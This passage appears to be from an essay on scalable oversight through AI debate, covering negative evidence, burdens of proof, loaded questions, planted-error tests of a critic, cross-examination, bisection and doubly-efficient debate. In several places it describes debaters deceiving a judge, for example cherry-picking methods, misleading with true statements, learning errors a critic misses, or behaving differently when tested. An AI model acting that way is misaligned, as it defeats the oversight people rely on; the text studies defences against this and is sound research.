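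Hahn and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why finding something is usually more convincing than finding nothing. Starting from even odds, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one if the test clears sound cases at a higher rate than it detects bad ones, and the two rates add up to more than 100%. Suppose a critic detects 70% of flawed analyses and clears 95% of sound ones. There is a 93% chance that an analysis is flawed if the critic reports a flaw, but only a 76% chance that it is sound if the critic reports nothing.

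### Whether the burden of proof explains the fallacy

Philosophers often illustrate the argument from ignorance with "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Some say that the speaker mistakenly shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues object that this labels the argument as weak without explaining why. A failure to disprove something is sometimes a good reason to believe it, so someone still has to explain why it isn't in this case. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argue that the ghost argument is weak because people think ghosts are unlikely to exist and because no test would be good at detecting them.

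This explains the ghost argument better, but judges still need burdens of proof. If the cleaner's books burn, a judge who applies Bayes' theorem can end up with a probability close to one half, and must then use the burden of proof to decide the case.

### How people judge negative evidence

Hahn and colleagues tested experimentally whether people's judgements follow the same pattern. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) had used conversations about two topics. People found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and 50 studies more convincing than one.

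In the first of the 2005 experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read conversations about four subjects, including the privatisation of public transport. In each conversation, a listener who leaned towards a claim heard an argument for it. The researchers varied whether the claim was positive or negative, how strongly the listener already believed it, and how reliable the source was. For privatisation, the source was either a research body or passers-by in a television street interview. Participants then rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10.

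| What the researchers varied | Average ratings |
|---|---|
| Source | 5.58 if more reliable, 3.21 if less reliable |
| Claim | 4.53 if positive, 4.27 if negative |
| Listener's earlier belief | 4.47 if stronger, 4.32 if weaker |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the source mattered about nine times as much as whether the claim was positive or negative. However, the experiment provides only indirect evidence about how people treat a search that found nothing, because the negative version of the privatisation conversation contained an argument that privatisation was not beneficial rather than a report of such a search.

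The second experiment, which was closer to the ghost argument, tested whether people consider how complete a source is. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic. The organiser tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If everyone has replied, you can be confident that he is coming, but if nobody has replied, you have learned almost nothing.

For this experiment, 72 undergraduates rated arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Each student saw one version of the argument on each subject. The version that resembled the ghost argument concluded that something was true because the source didn't deny it. For example, one argument concluded that a secret treaty existed because no newspaper article had said it didn't.

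Students gave arguments of this form a low average rating of 3.36, but they didn't treat all of them as worthless. In the library case, the average was 6.16 for concluding that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as absent, but only 4.0 for concluding that it was absent because the catalogue didn't list it as present. Students found direct positive evidence more convincing than either argument.

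These results count against treating every argument from ignorance as a fallacy, since people evidently distinguish good ones from bad ones. But the researchers had no correct ratings for comparison, so we can't tell whether people gave negative evidence the right weight. A debate judge should therefore have the critic's detection rate as a number instead of guessing it from how thorough the critic sounds.

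### When a rule demands an impossible proof

Lawyers use the term *probatio diabolica*, or "devil's proof", when one side must prove something it cannot prove. Legal systems usually respond by reversing the burden of proof or by giving that side further rights.

Suppose a company has patented a way of making a product, and a rival starts selling the same product. To win an infringement suit, the company would normally have to prove that the rival used the patented process, but it can't see inside the rival's factory. A court could presume that the rival used the process unless the rival shows that it used another. Alternatively, the court could make the rival hand over information about its manufacturing.

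Reversing the burden works here because the rival can prove that it did not use the alleged process by showing which process it did use. A suspect with an alibi likewise proves that he was not at the crime scene by showing where he was.

American employment law has a similar rule, known as McDonnell Douglas. In the version Tuzet takes from the judge and scholar Richard Posner, a job applicant who alleges racial discrimination can begin by showing that he was qualified and that the employer chose someone of another race. If the employer offers no evidence of another reason, the applicant wins. Posner justifies this by arguing that an employer with an innocent reason could give evidence of it without much difficulty.

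Sometimes the accused has no evidence that could disprove an accusation. Walton discusses a television interview in which Glenn Beck asked Keith Ellison, the first Muslim elected to the US Congress, to prove that he was not working with the country's enemies. No alibi could prove this, because a careful spy would behave just like a loyal congressman. If Beck had to prove the accusation, he might fail even if it were true, since spies hide the evidence. But making Ellison disprove it would only give him an impossible task instead. Walton thinks the best reply to such a charge is usually to tell the accuser to prove it or withdraw it, although he admits that some suspicion tends to remain.

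The same thing can happen in the wage debate. If the critic suspects a flaw but can't find one, the judge could reverse the burden and require the proponent to prove that all 100 steps are sound. A proponent that knows no more than the critic about where a flaw might be can't do this either.

A narrower suspicion may justify reversing the burden of proof. Suppose the critic thinks the proponent tried 30 comparison groups and reported only the one with the largest rise in wages. The critic can't prove this from the finished analysis. But if the software keeps a complete log that the proponent can't edit, the proponent can settle the question by producing the log. So before reversing a burden, whoever writes the rules should ask what evidence the other side would have to produce and whether that side is likely to have it.

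Giving the critic more rights is often safer. The judge could let it see the data, the code and the discarded results, and rerun any step. The critic may still miss a flaw, but this access should make it more likely to find one. An honest proponent also has a reason to agree, because a search that finds nothing becomes stronger evidence for the claim. If access raises the detection rate from 5% to 90%, the chance that a flaw exists after such a search falls from 49% to 9%.

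### Measuring the detection rate

The judge should give "no flaw was found" only as much weight as the critic's known detection rate supports. If nobody can estimate that rate, the critic's report should hardly change the judge's view. The judge also shouldn't rely on the critic's own estimate of the rate, since a critic that overlooks a type of error may not know that it does.

Developers could measure the rate by planting errors in a set of analyses that experts have already checked. They would insert one serious error into each analysis in half of the set, then give the whole set to the critic without saying which ones they changed. The share of planted errors that the critic finds is an estimate of d, and the share of unchanged analyses in which it reports nothing is an estimate of s.

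Testing a critic on more planted errors gives a more precise estimate of its detection rate. If it finds 90 out of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 83% to 94%. If it finds 9 out of 10, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. A cautious judge could use the lower end of the interval. If a flaw was as likely as not before the search and the critic raises no false alarms, a search that finds nothing then leaves a 15% chance of a flaw for the critic tested on 100 errors and a 29% chance for the one tested on 10.

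A test that uses planted errors to measure how well a critic finds mistakes has to match the real search. A critic that has an hour and all the files may find many more errors than one that has a minute and a summary. If a critic checks only a random 50 of 100 steps, and just one step is bad, it will find that step at most half of the time, however good it is at checking. A model might also detect that it is being tested and search harder than usual, so testers should plant errors in its ordinary work too.

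A more serious difficulty is that errors that are easy to plant may also be easy to find. Developers can reverse a sign or delete some rows in seconds, but it takes skill to write a plausible argument for the wrong comparison group. Suppose half of all real flaws are coding errors, of which the critic finds 95%, and half are bad comparisons, of which it finds 10%. The critic then finds 52.5% of real flaws, but a test that used only coding errors would show a rate of 95%. If there was a 50% chance of a flaw before the search, there is still a 32% chance of one after the critic finds nothing, and about 95% of that remaining chance is due to bad comparisons. The developers should therefore give the judge a separate detection rate for each type of error. In this example, the judge could stop worrying about the code and ask the proponent to defend its choice of workers.

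Training can make the measured rate out of date. If the proponent wins whenever the critic misses a flaw, it may learn to make the kinds of errors that the critic misses, even if nobody intends it. The rate measured on last month's planted errors would then overstate how often the critic catches errors in this month's analyses. One possible remedy is to train a copy of the proponent to plant the errors, rewarding it for those that the critic misses. The resulting rate would probably be lower than for ordinary mistakes, but a better guide to what the critic would miss if the proponent were trying to deceive it.

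Developers can also estimate a critic's detection rate from real errors by using a second critic, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many appear in a second catch. If the second critic finds 15 genuine flaws in a set of analyses, and the first critic, working separately, found 12 of those 15, the first critic's detection rate is about 80%. This assumes that the flaws the second critic finds are no easier for the first to find than other flaws are. Two copies of the same model would find many of the same flaws and miss many of the same ones, so the estimates for both would be too high. Critics from different developers, or a person and a model, would give a more reliable estimate, but this method cannot count flaws that every available critic misses.

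## Handling questions that contain hidden claims

A debater can avoid the burden of proof by putting a claim inside a question. If the critic in the wage debate asks "Why did you hide the results for the other comparison groups?", it accuses the proponent of hiding results without asserting that any existed. A proponent who answers "Because they were unreliable" concedes both that the results existed and that it hid them. These two claims are presuppositions, which are claims that a question assumes and that anyone who answers it directly accepts.

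Textbooks call the unfair use of such questions the fallacy of many questions, or of the complex question.

### From two questions in one to entrapment

Aristotle described the fallacy as making "two questions into one". ICAR's *Many Questions*, an encyclopedia entry from a French language-research laboratory, explains that he was writing about formal debates in which the respondent could answer only yes or no. Suppose a picture is half white and half black, and the questioner asks whether it is white. If the respondent says yes, the questioner points to the black half, and if the respondent says no, to the white half. In conversation anyone would reply that it is half of each, but the rules of the debate didn't allow that. Aristotle's solution was to add a rule that each question must concern a single statement about a single thing.

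The Greeks also knew the version that modern textbooks use. Eubulides, a contemporary of Plato, was famous for the question "Have you lost your horns?" Anyone who answers yes or no concedes that they once had horns. Alexinus, a member of his school, asked another philosopher whether he had stopped beating his father. The philosopher replied that he had neither been beating his father nor stopped. Alexinus told him to clear up the ambiguity with a plain yes or no.

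*The Fallacy of Many Questions* (Walton, 1999) explains the fallacy as a combination of complexity, loadedness and unfair entrapment. A question is complex if its presupposition has several parts, joined by a word such as "and", "or" or "if". It is loaded if the respondent is not committed to the presupposition. Neither feature is a fault in itself. Asking a friend to pick Fred up and take him to the university is complex but fair, and public policy debates could hardly do without complex questions. The fallacy occurs when the questioner uses these features to stop the respondent from giving a reasonable answer.

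The same question can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. "When did you stop cheating on your income tax returns?" is a trap for someone who has never cheated, but a lawyer can properly ask it of a witness who has already admitted cheating.

Walton describes a police interrogation in which an investigator asked a young man with an intellectual disability whether he had hidden the murder weapon in the field or the chimney. He said the chimney, but the police searched it and found nothing. It later became clear that he had never been near the scene and had picked one of the two answers to please the investigator.

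### Why the respondent has more to do

A respondent can avoid accepting a question's hidden claim by giving what linguists call a corrective answer, which rejects the question instead of answering it. This takes more work. Macagno (2023), in *Presuppositional Fallacies*, writes that it can involve stopping the dialogue, rejecting the question, explaining why, and sometimes also showing that the presupposition is unacceptable. The questioner has then shifted the burden of proof without proving anything. Rejecting the question can also make the respondent look rude or evasive.

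In an example from Walton's earlier paper on the burden of proof, a member of parliament asks, "Why are my constituents the targets of such savage and unacceptable cutbacks?" The minister answers that the government is doing its best to retrain employees and to act humanely. This may be true, but it doesn't dispute the description "savage and unacceptable", so the government sounds guilty. Walton quotes a French proverb that Whately applied to this mistake, *qui s'excuse, s'accuse* (whoever makes excuses accuses himself).

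The question has twelve words. To deal with everything in it, the minister would need about five replies:

| What the question contains | The kind of reply it needs |
|---|---|
| There are cutbacks | Say whether spending has fallen, and by how much |
| They are aimed at these constituents | Compare the cuts with those elsewhere |
| They are savage | Show that they are moderate |
| They are unacceptable | Show that they are justified |
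| Why is the government making them? | Give the reason |

The count changes with how finely one divides the question, but the imbalance remains. The minister could avoid most of this work by asking what makes the cuts savage and unacceptable. Walton holds that the questioner must support a contentious presupposition if someone challenges it, so one short challenge would return the burden to the questioner. This works only if the audience or the judge knows the rule.

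People often miss the chance to challenge a presupposition because accepting presuppositions is normally sensible. Moldovan (2022) gives the example "John stopped smoking" in *Questions, Presuppositions and Fallacies*. A listener who didn't know that John used to smoke will usually treat it as something everyone in the conversation accepts. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. It saves a lot of time, but it also means that a disputed claim may get less scrutiny when it is presupposed than when it is asserted.

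### What makes a loaded question unfair

Pilgram and Polcar challenge Walton's definition in *Questioning The Fallacy Of Many Questions* (2006). They imagine someone who claims, "I have always treated my spouse well." An opponent asks, "Have you stopped beating your spouse?" Answering yes or no would defeat the claim, so the question appears to meet Walton's definition of the fallacy. But if the speaker has in fact been violent, the opponent has exposed a contradiction, which is a legitimate way to win an argument. The counterexample seems weaker if the speaker is free to say "I never did", because Walton could then reply that the question was not a trap.

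Pilgram and Polcar prefer the pragma-dialectical definition, under which the questioner is at fault for falsely presenting a claim as a shared starting point. A loaded question is therefore fair if the respondent is committed to the presupposition. This can be hard to establish, because nobody lists all their commitments before an argument, so Pilgram and Polcar look for cases in which the commitments are clear. A questioner is at fault for presupposing something that the respondent has explicitly denied, or the standpoint that the two are arguing about.

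Pilgram and Polcar apply their analysis to a 2001 television interview in which Jeremy Paxman questioned the British prime minister, Tony Blair. Paxman said that Blair had promised to rebuild the National Health Service in five years, and asked whether he had underestimated the task. Blair said he didn't think so. When Paxman asked why he had said five years, Blair replied, "We didn't." He later acknowledged that the statement was in his party's manifesto. Pilgram and Polcar consider Paxman's question fair, because Blair had not disowned the promise beforehand and the promise was not itself the point in dispute. They think Blair committed a fallacy by leaving it unclear what he accepted.

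Jacquette (1994) argues in *Many questions Begs the Question* that the fallacy of many questions is a form of circular reasoning. Moldovan sets out the argument for the question "Do you regret having been unfair to your political opponents?" The first step is that you can only answer yes or no. Either answer implies that you were unfair, so you were unfair. The first step already contains this conclusion, because the question presupposes it.

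Moldovan objects that the first step of Jacquette's reconstruction is plainly false, since people can refuse to answer yes or no, and that an argument with such an obvious fault would fool nobody. The reconstruction also reaches its conclusion before the respondent has said anything, whereas the trick depends on getting an answer. These objections seem right for ordinary conversation, but in an examination, an interrogation or a debate with fixed answer options, the first step can be true, and Jacquette's version fits better.

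Moldovan thinks a question is fallacious only if its presupposition is new to the conversation and controversial, and the questioner is trying to get the respondent to accept it by answering. It doesn't matter whether the presupposition is true. If two people both believe that France has a king, one can ask the other how old the king is without committing a fallacy.

To compare these views, suppose the critic asks, "Why did you leave out the workers who changed jobs?" The proponent did leave them out but has never said so.

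| View | When a loaded question is fair | The critic's question |
|---|---|---|
| Walton | The respondent has accepted the presupposition, or has room to reject it | Fair if the proponent may correct it |
| Pragma-dialectics | Both sides already share the presupposition | Fair if the proponent's own code commits it to the omission |
| Pilgram and Polcar's two clear cases | The respondent hasn't denied the presupposition, and it isn't the questioner's standpoint | Fair |
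| Jacquette, by implication | The presupposition isn't what the questioner has to prove | Fair, unless the omission is the point in dispute |
| Moldovan | The presupposition is already accepted, or is uncontroversial | Fair if the critic could expect the proponent to agree |

Pilgram and Polcar's test is the easiest for a judge to apply, because the judge needs only the record of the debate and doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. But a question can be fair to both debaters and still lead to a wrong verdict. This can happen if both AI systems wrongly believe that the programme enrolled only unemployed people and the question presupposes it. The logician Lennart Åqvist's older definition, which rules out questions with false presuppositions, is a poor account of unfairness but comes closer to what the judge should worry about.

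### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is Walton's rule that the asker must prove a presupposition once someone challenges it. Charles Hamblin, who wrote an influential book on fallacies, thought that "Have you stopped beating your spouse?" was a proper question if the questioner had first asked "Did you used to beat your spouse?" and received a yes. Pilgram and Polcar point out that the earlier question has presuppositions too, such as that the respondent has a spouse and understands what is meant. Requiring the asker to confirm every presupposition, without waiting for a challenge, would mean asking questions forever or stopping at an arbitrary point.

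If presuppositions are examined only when challenged, the respondent can waste time by challenging ones that nobody seriously doubts. The judge could limit this by requiring the respondent to give a reason for each challenge, as with any other objection to a presumption.

Another remedy is to divide the question, as Aristotle's rule required, but this lengthens the debate. If the critic has to split a question like the one about cutbacks into five parts, and each part takes one question and one reply, the exchange uses ten statements. A debate limited to 40 statements would have room for only four such questions.

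The respondent could also be allowed to correct the question without penalty, as people do in everyday talk. In ICAR's example, someone asks how your weekend by the sea was, and nobody thinks you are dodging the question if you say you had to postpone it. In a debate, however, correcting the question is also a convenient way to avoid a good one, as Blair's "We didn't" shows. The judge should therefore treat the correction as a claim. A proponent that replies "I left nobody out" loses credit if the code shows otherwise.

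The respondent can sometimes answer a question without accepting its presupposition. Macagno notes that people sometimes grant a presupposition only for the sake of argument. If the proponent is asked why it ignored the error in step 40, it could say that it knows of no error there, but that removing the step would change the estimated rise in wages by only 0.1 percentage points. This may settle the matter faster than arguing about whether there was an error, as long as the judge doesn't record the answer as an admission.

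### Where hidden claims enter an AI debate

The question that the developers set for a debate can itself contain a false claim. In an old and probably untrue story, Charles II asks the Royal Society why a dead fish makes a full bowl of water overflow when a live one doesn't. In fact, a live fish makes it overflow too. "By how much did the training programme raise wages?" could mislead a debate in the same way if the programme had no effect. If the developers assign one system the answer "4%" and the other "7%", neither gains by saying that wages didn't rise because of the programme, and the judge may pick the better-argued of two wrong answers.

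If a question assumes that a programme raised wages, developers can first ask whether it did, or add "the question assumes something false" to the permitted answers. Walton makes a similar point about multiple-choice examinations that leave out "none of the above". The extra option has a drawback, because a system assigned to defend it will look for a doubtful assumption even in sound questions.

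The judge's own questions may be more dangerous than the critic's, because both debaters have an incentive to please the judge. If the judge asks the critic, "Which error in step 40 is the most serious?", a model trained to win may well name one even if there is none. Asking "Is there an error in step 40?" first takes an extra turn but lets the critic say no.

Debaters' statements can also carry presuppositions. Moldovan treats this as a related fallacy, in which the speaker aims to persuade an audience rather than get an admission from an opponent. If a proponent writes, "After we removed the bias in the comparison group, wages still rose by 6%," it asserts the 6% rise but only presupposes that it removed the bias. A critic that attacks the figure may leave the more doubtful claim unchallenged, and a judge who treats uncontested claims as settled would then accept it. The judge should treat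 a debater's silence as conceding only what the opponent openly asserted.

### Three devices from human debates

Barnes and Christiano ran into several of these problems when people debated physics questions, and changed the rules in response. Three of the changes help with loaded questions, though that was not their specific purpose.

They stopped asking the judge whether a claim is true and instead asked which of two answers to a question is better. They give the example "The King of France is bald", which is awkward to call true or false because France has no king. If the question is what the king's hair looks like, "France has no king" is clearly a better answer than "He is bald". When one debater asks and answers a smaller question, the other may also propose a different answer. In the wage debate, the proponent might ask itself "How did the programme raise wages?" and answer "By teaching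 people to use new software." The critic could offer "Nothing so far shows that it did" as the better answer, without first having to accept that the programme raised wages.

This device works only if the critic can choose its answer, so it doesn't help when the developers have assigned both sides answers that share a false presupposition. "Better" is also vaguer than "true", and a judge may prefer a helpful-sounding answer to being told that the question is mistaken.

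The second device deals with true statements that mislead when put together. Suppose the proponent says that the trainees' wages rose by 6%, that the rise began the month after the course ended, and that other workers' wages stayed flat. All three statements are correct, but the proponent has left out that most of the trainees lived in a region that raised its minimum wage that month. Under Barnes and Christiano's original rules, the critic had to choose one statement to examine next, and would have lost on any of them.

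They therefore added a question to every round, asking which overall answer is better given that round's questions and answers. The critic can choose to debate this question instead of a single statement, which they call a meta-debate. It can then argue that the three facts don't support the conclusion because the minimum wage explains them just as well. The drawback is that the judge has to consider several statements together, which is the kind of task that debate was supposed to break into smaller pieces. A dishonest critic can also call a good inference misleading, so the critic should have to say what the statements leave out.

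The third device, cross-examination, stops a debater from changing the meaning of an earlier claim. Suppose the proponent says early on that it compared the trainees with "similar workers". If the critic objects that the trainees were more ambitious, the proponent says the other workers had also applied for the course. If the critic objects that very few applicants were turned away, the proponent says "similar" meant similar in age and earlier pay. Each reply sounds reasonable on its own, but no single group of workers fits both.

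Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, the software saves a copy of a debater whenever the debater makes a statement. The critic can later question that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. The critic asks the copy whether the comparison workers had all applied for the course. The critic can then object to the small number of applicants if the copy says yes, or to the difference in ambition if it says no. If the debater later contradicts its copy, the critic can quote both answers to the judge.

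Cross-examination is especially useful for claims that a speaker only hints at. Macagno observes that the wording fixes some presuppositions, as when "stop" implies that something was going on before, and a speaker can hardly disown these. With looser hints, the speaker can say the listener misunderstood, and the listener then has to defend an interpretation as well as an objection. A critic that suspects a hidden claim can ask the copy directly whether it is making it. The rules against loaded questions have to apply here too, or the critic could trap the copy by asking, "Why did you think the workers' ambition didn't matter?"

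Cross-examination also has theoretical support. Without it, debate can in principle settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they provide little evidence about how well cross-examination works with real debaters.

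Barnes and Christiano proposed a different method for the human debates, because nobody can save a copy of a person. They would bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. They also used a "question-definer", who explained what the original question meant without seeing the debate. Developers could use one to say whether "by how much" in the wage question allows the answer "not at all".

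### Testing whether a model rejects a false presupposition

All these remedies work only if a debater or judge notices the hidden claim. Developers can test this with pairs of questions that differ only in whether the presupposition is true. For example, they could ask why an analysis left out part-time workers, once about an analysis that left them out and once about one that included them. They should count how often the model rejects a false presupposition and how often it wrongly rejects a true one.

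How often a model rejects true presuppositions can matter more than how often it rejects false ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have a false presupposition, and that a model rejects 80% of the false presuppositions and 10% of the true ones. It then makes 40 justified corrections and 95 unjustified ones, so about 70% of its corrections are wrong. If the asker must prove every presupposition that the model rejects, most of that work is wasted. If the model rejected only 2% of the true presuppositions, it would make 19 unjustified corrections, or about 32% of the total.

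As with planted errors, the test should match the real debate, where a model can lose by admitting that a question is fair. Developers should also plant false presuppositions separately in the set question, the judge's questions and the opponent's statements, because a model that readily corrects an opponent may still defer to the judge.

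## Finding one wrong step in a long argument

A critic who suspects that a long analysis is wrong may have no idea where to look, whereas a debater who suspects a loaded question knows which sentence to examine. How much work the search takes depends on how many steps are wrong and whether the critic can work out what the intermediate results should have been.

### Checking steps at random

Suppose the wage analysis has 1,000 steps instead of 100, and the critic checks 50 of them at random. If one step is wrong, the critic has a 5% chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance. If 100 steps are wrong, the critic has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them with 50 checks.

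In general, if a fraction w of the steps is wrong, m random checks miss every wrong step with a probability of about (1 − w)^m. With 100 wrong steps this is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The exact chance is slightly lower because the critic never checks the same step twice, which the table takes into account:

| Wrong steps among 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
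|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |

If one step in ten is wrong, about 29 checks are enough, even for an analysis of a million steps. But if only one step in the whole analysis is wrong, doubling its length doubles the number of checks needed.

A proponent's claim can guarantee that a lie involves many errors. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that needs the support of most published papers. The critic's job becomes much easier if the proponent says that two-thirds of the papers support it, instead of a bare majority. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the proponent must have misdescribed at least one-sixth of them. A critic who picks a random paper from the two-thirds has at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of exposing the lie, and 11 such checks will expose it about 96% of the time.

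All these figures assume that a checker can judge each step on its own and never makes a mistake. The wage analysis could easily break the first assumption. "Employed" might mean anyone with a job in step 20 but only full-time workers in step 60, and a checker who saw just one of those steps would find nothing wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

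Zhang and colleagues drop the second assumption. In their protocol, a human judge checks one detail after another, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Extra checks make false acceptance less likely but also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of sound steps, a completely sound analysis has about a 60% chance of surviving 50 checks and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 950. So in a long search, the judge should recheck a failed step before rejecting the claim.

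For some calculations, the critic can detect an error without locating it. Zhang and colleagues use Freivalds' check, which tests the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose the proponent claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing C in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The critic can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about three million. If any entry in C is wrong, at least half of all possible lists will make the two results differ, so checking five random lists leaves at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. The test works because every entry affects the result in a known way, which isn't true of the sentences in an argument.

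### Halving the dispute

There is a much quicker way to settle a dispute between two parties who ran the same computation and got different results. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes how a client with a weak computer can give a task to several servers and learn the correct answer as long as at least one is honest.

When two servers disagree, a referee asks each for its result halfway through the computation. The referee may be the client. If the halfway results match, the servers first diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one step is left, then carries out that step.

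For example, suppose two servers add up eight wage payments. The first reports a total of 84 and the second reports 86:

| Payment | Amount | First server's running total | Second server's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 15 | 34 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 43 | 43 |
| 5 | 20 | 63 | 63 |
| 6 | 4 | 67 | 69 |
| 7 | 11 | 78 | 80 |
| 8 | 6 | 84 | 86 |

The referee, who hasn't seen the running totals, asks for the total after payment 4. Both servers report 43, so the dispute is about payments 5 to 8. After payment 6 they report 67 and 69, but after payment 5 they both report 63, so they disagree about payment 6. That payment is 4, so the referee adds 4 to 63, gets 67, and rules against the second server. This takes three questions and one addition. A computation of 1,000 steps would take about 10 questions, because 2^10 is 1,024, and a million steps would take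 about 20.

If one server is honest, any total that both report is correct, so the referee starts checking the disputed step from a correct number. If both are dishonest, the referee may expose one and still accept a wrong answer from the other.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to the training of AI models, which developers often pay other companies to do. The referee finds the first training step at which two companies' results differ, then the first such operation within that step. The referee repeats only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The companies save copies of the model during training so that they need to retrain only the disputed stretch, which is less than 6% of the training if they save 20 copies. Arun and colleagues estimate that the whole arrangement multiplies the computing needed for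 training by less than ten, whereas a cryptographic proof that the training was correct would multiply it by at least 10,000.

### When the critic doesn't know the correct results

Halving works only if the honest party knows the correct intermediate results. In the protocol of *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), both parties first privately compute the machine's full state at every step, so the challenger can point to the first state that differs from its own. Halving therefore saves the referee much work, but the challenger must still do the whole computation.

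The honest parties' results also have to match exactly. Arun and colleagues found that results can differ even between computers running the same program. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. The researchers had to write software that keeps the order the same on every chip, which made a small language model about 60% slower to train and run.

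A natural-language argument has a more serious version of this problem, because its earlier steps often don't determine the next one. Suppose 80 of the 100 steps in the wage analysis are computations and 20 are judgements. If the critic reruns the proponent's code with the same choices, halving will find a false figure among the 80 computations in about seven questions. But if the critic does its own analysis and chooses a different comparison group at step 15, most of its later figures will differ from the proponent's even if neither side has made a mistake. Halving would lead the judge to step 15, where the two analyses diverge, but it wouldn't show which choice was better. If the critic has only a general reason to doubt the conclusion, it has no intermediate results to compare.

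An argument can also mislead without containing a wrong step. Irving and colleagues noticed this with simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The wage proponent could do the same with its choice of methods. If 60 steps each involve a choice between two defensible methods, and one method in each pair raises the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, a proponent that always picks the higher one can turn no effect into a 6% rise in wages. Irving and colleagues suggest that the critic could reply with an equally plausible simulation that gives a different answer, but they admit that a dishonest critic could use the same reply against a reasonable result.

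### The assumption behind the original debate theorem

Irving and colleagues used halving for calculations far too long for anyone to write out. Suppose the proponent says there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are really 168. The critic makes the proponent give separate counts for the two halves of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if the proponent's counts add up to 169, at least one of them must be wrong. The critic picks a wrong half, the proponent splits that half in two, and so on. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

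This is one case of a general theorem. If the judge can check the final claim quickly and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, even if answering it directly would take an enormous amount of time. The proof treats a debate as a game. The proponent is right if it can choose its statements so that, whatever the critic replies, the debate ends in a claim the judge can verify. The judge sees only one of the many possible sequences of statements, but that sequence is good evidence of who is right if both sides chose their statements perfectly, just as a single game between two excellent chess players is good evidence of who had the better position.

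The theorem assumes that the critic can always tell which sub-claim is false. The critic can do this for primes up to 1,000 by counting them. For primes up to 2^200, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^100 operations, or about 10^30. The critic would need a similar calculation to know which half of the proponent's count to challenge. The theorem allows for this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real critic that couldn't do the calculation would have to guess between two halves in each of 200 rounds, and would almost certainly end up at a number about which the proponent had told the truth.

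### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced this assumption with a more realistic one. In the simplest version of its protocol, the proponent writes out every step, the critic names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The critic can go through the written steps one at a time, so it no longer has to know the result of a huge unwritten calculation. The honest side does little more work than solving the problem directly would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

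An extension of the protocol covers steps on which people might disagree. For example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and tells an AI system to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. The proponent might estimate a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study. If the critic disputes this estimate, the judge puts the question to several people. The proponent wins if close to 75% of them see a flaw, and the critic wins otherwise.

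The debaters settle each uncertain step with a shared random number, so that the proponent can't choose the outcomes that suit it. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.40 and 0.85 give 0.25. Since 0.25 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as at least one debater chose its number at random. In the wage case, if statisticians were evenly split between two methods, chance would decide between them, and the proponent could no longer pick the favourable method 60 times in a row.

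The number of human judgements stays small only if slight errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion too much. Let K be the most the conclusion's probability can change, in percentage points, when the probability for every judgement changes by at most one point. The number of judgements the judge needs grows in proportion to K², so a K of 10 requires 25 times as many as a K of 2. In the worst case K is about as large as the number of steps, and asking people about every step would then take fewer judgements.

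The protocol requires the proponent to write an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by researchers behind the protocol, explains why this may be impossible in practice. A model may reach an answer in a few steps by relying on patterns it learned from its training data, while an argument that a person could check might be as long as the data. The post therefore considers expanding only the disputed steps. Suppose a model's argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each of them to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation would have a million steps, but the proponent could write the short version, let the critic choose one step, and explain only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps.

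But the critic again has to know which step to choose. If neither debater can tell which of the 1,000 short steps is wrong, the critic may have to work through the explanation of every one, which means going through the million steps the shortcut was meant to avoid.

Requiring the proponent to write out its argument shifts some of the work of refutation from the critic to the proponent. For the wage analysis, the judge could require the code, the intermediate figures, and a reason for each choice of method. If the proponent left out a step, it would fail to meet its burden of proof, and the critic wouldn't have to reconstruct the step. The critic would still have to read everything the proponent supplied.

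### Cheap for the judge, expensive for the critic

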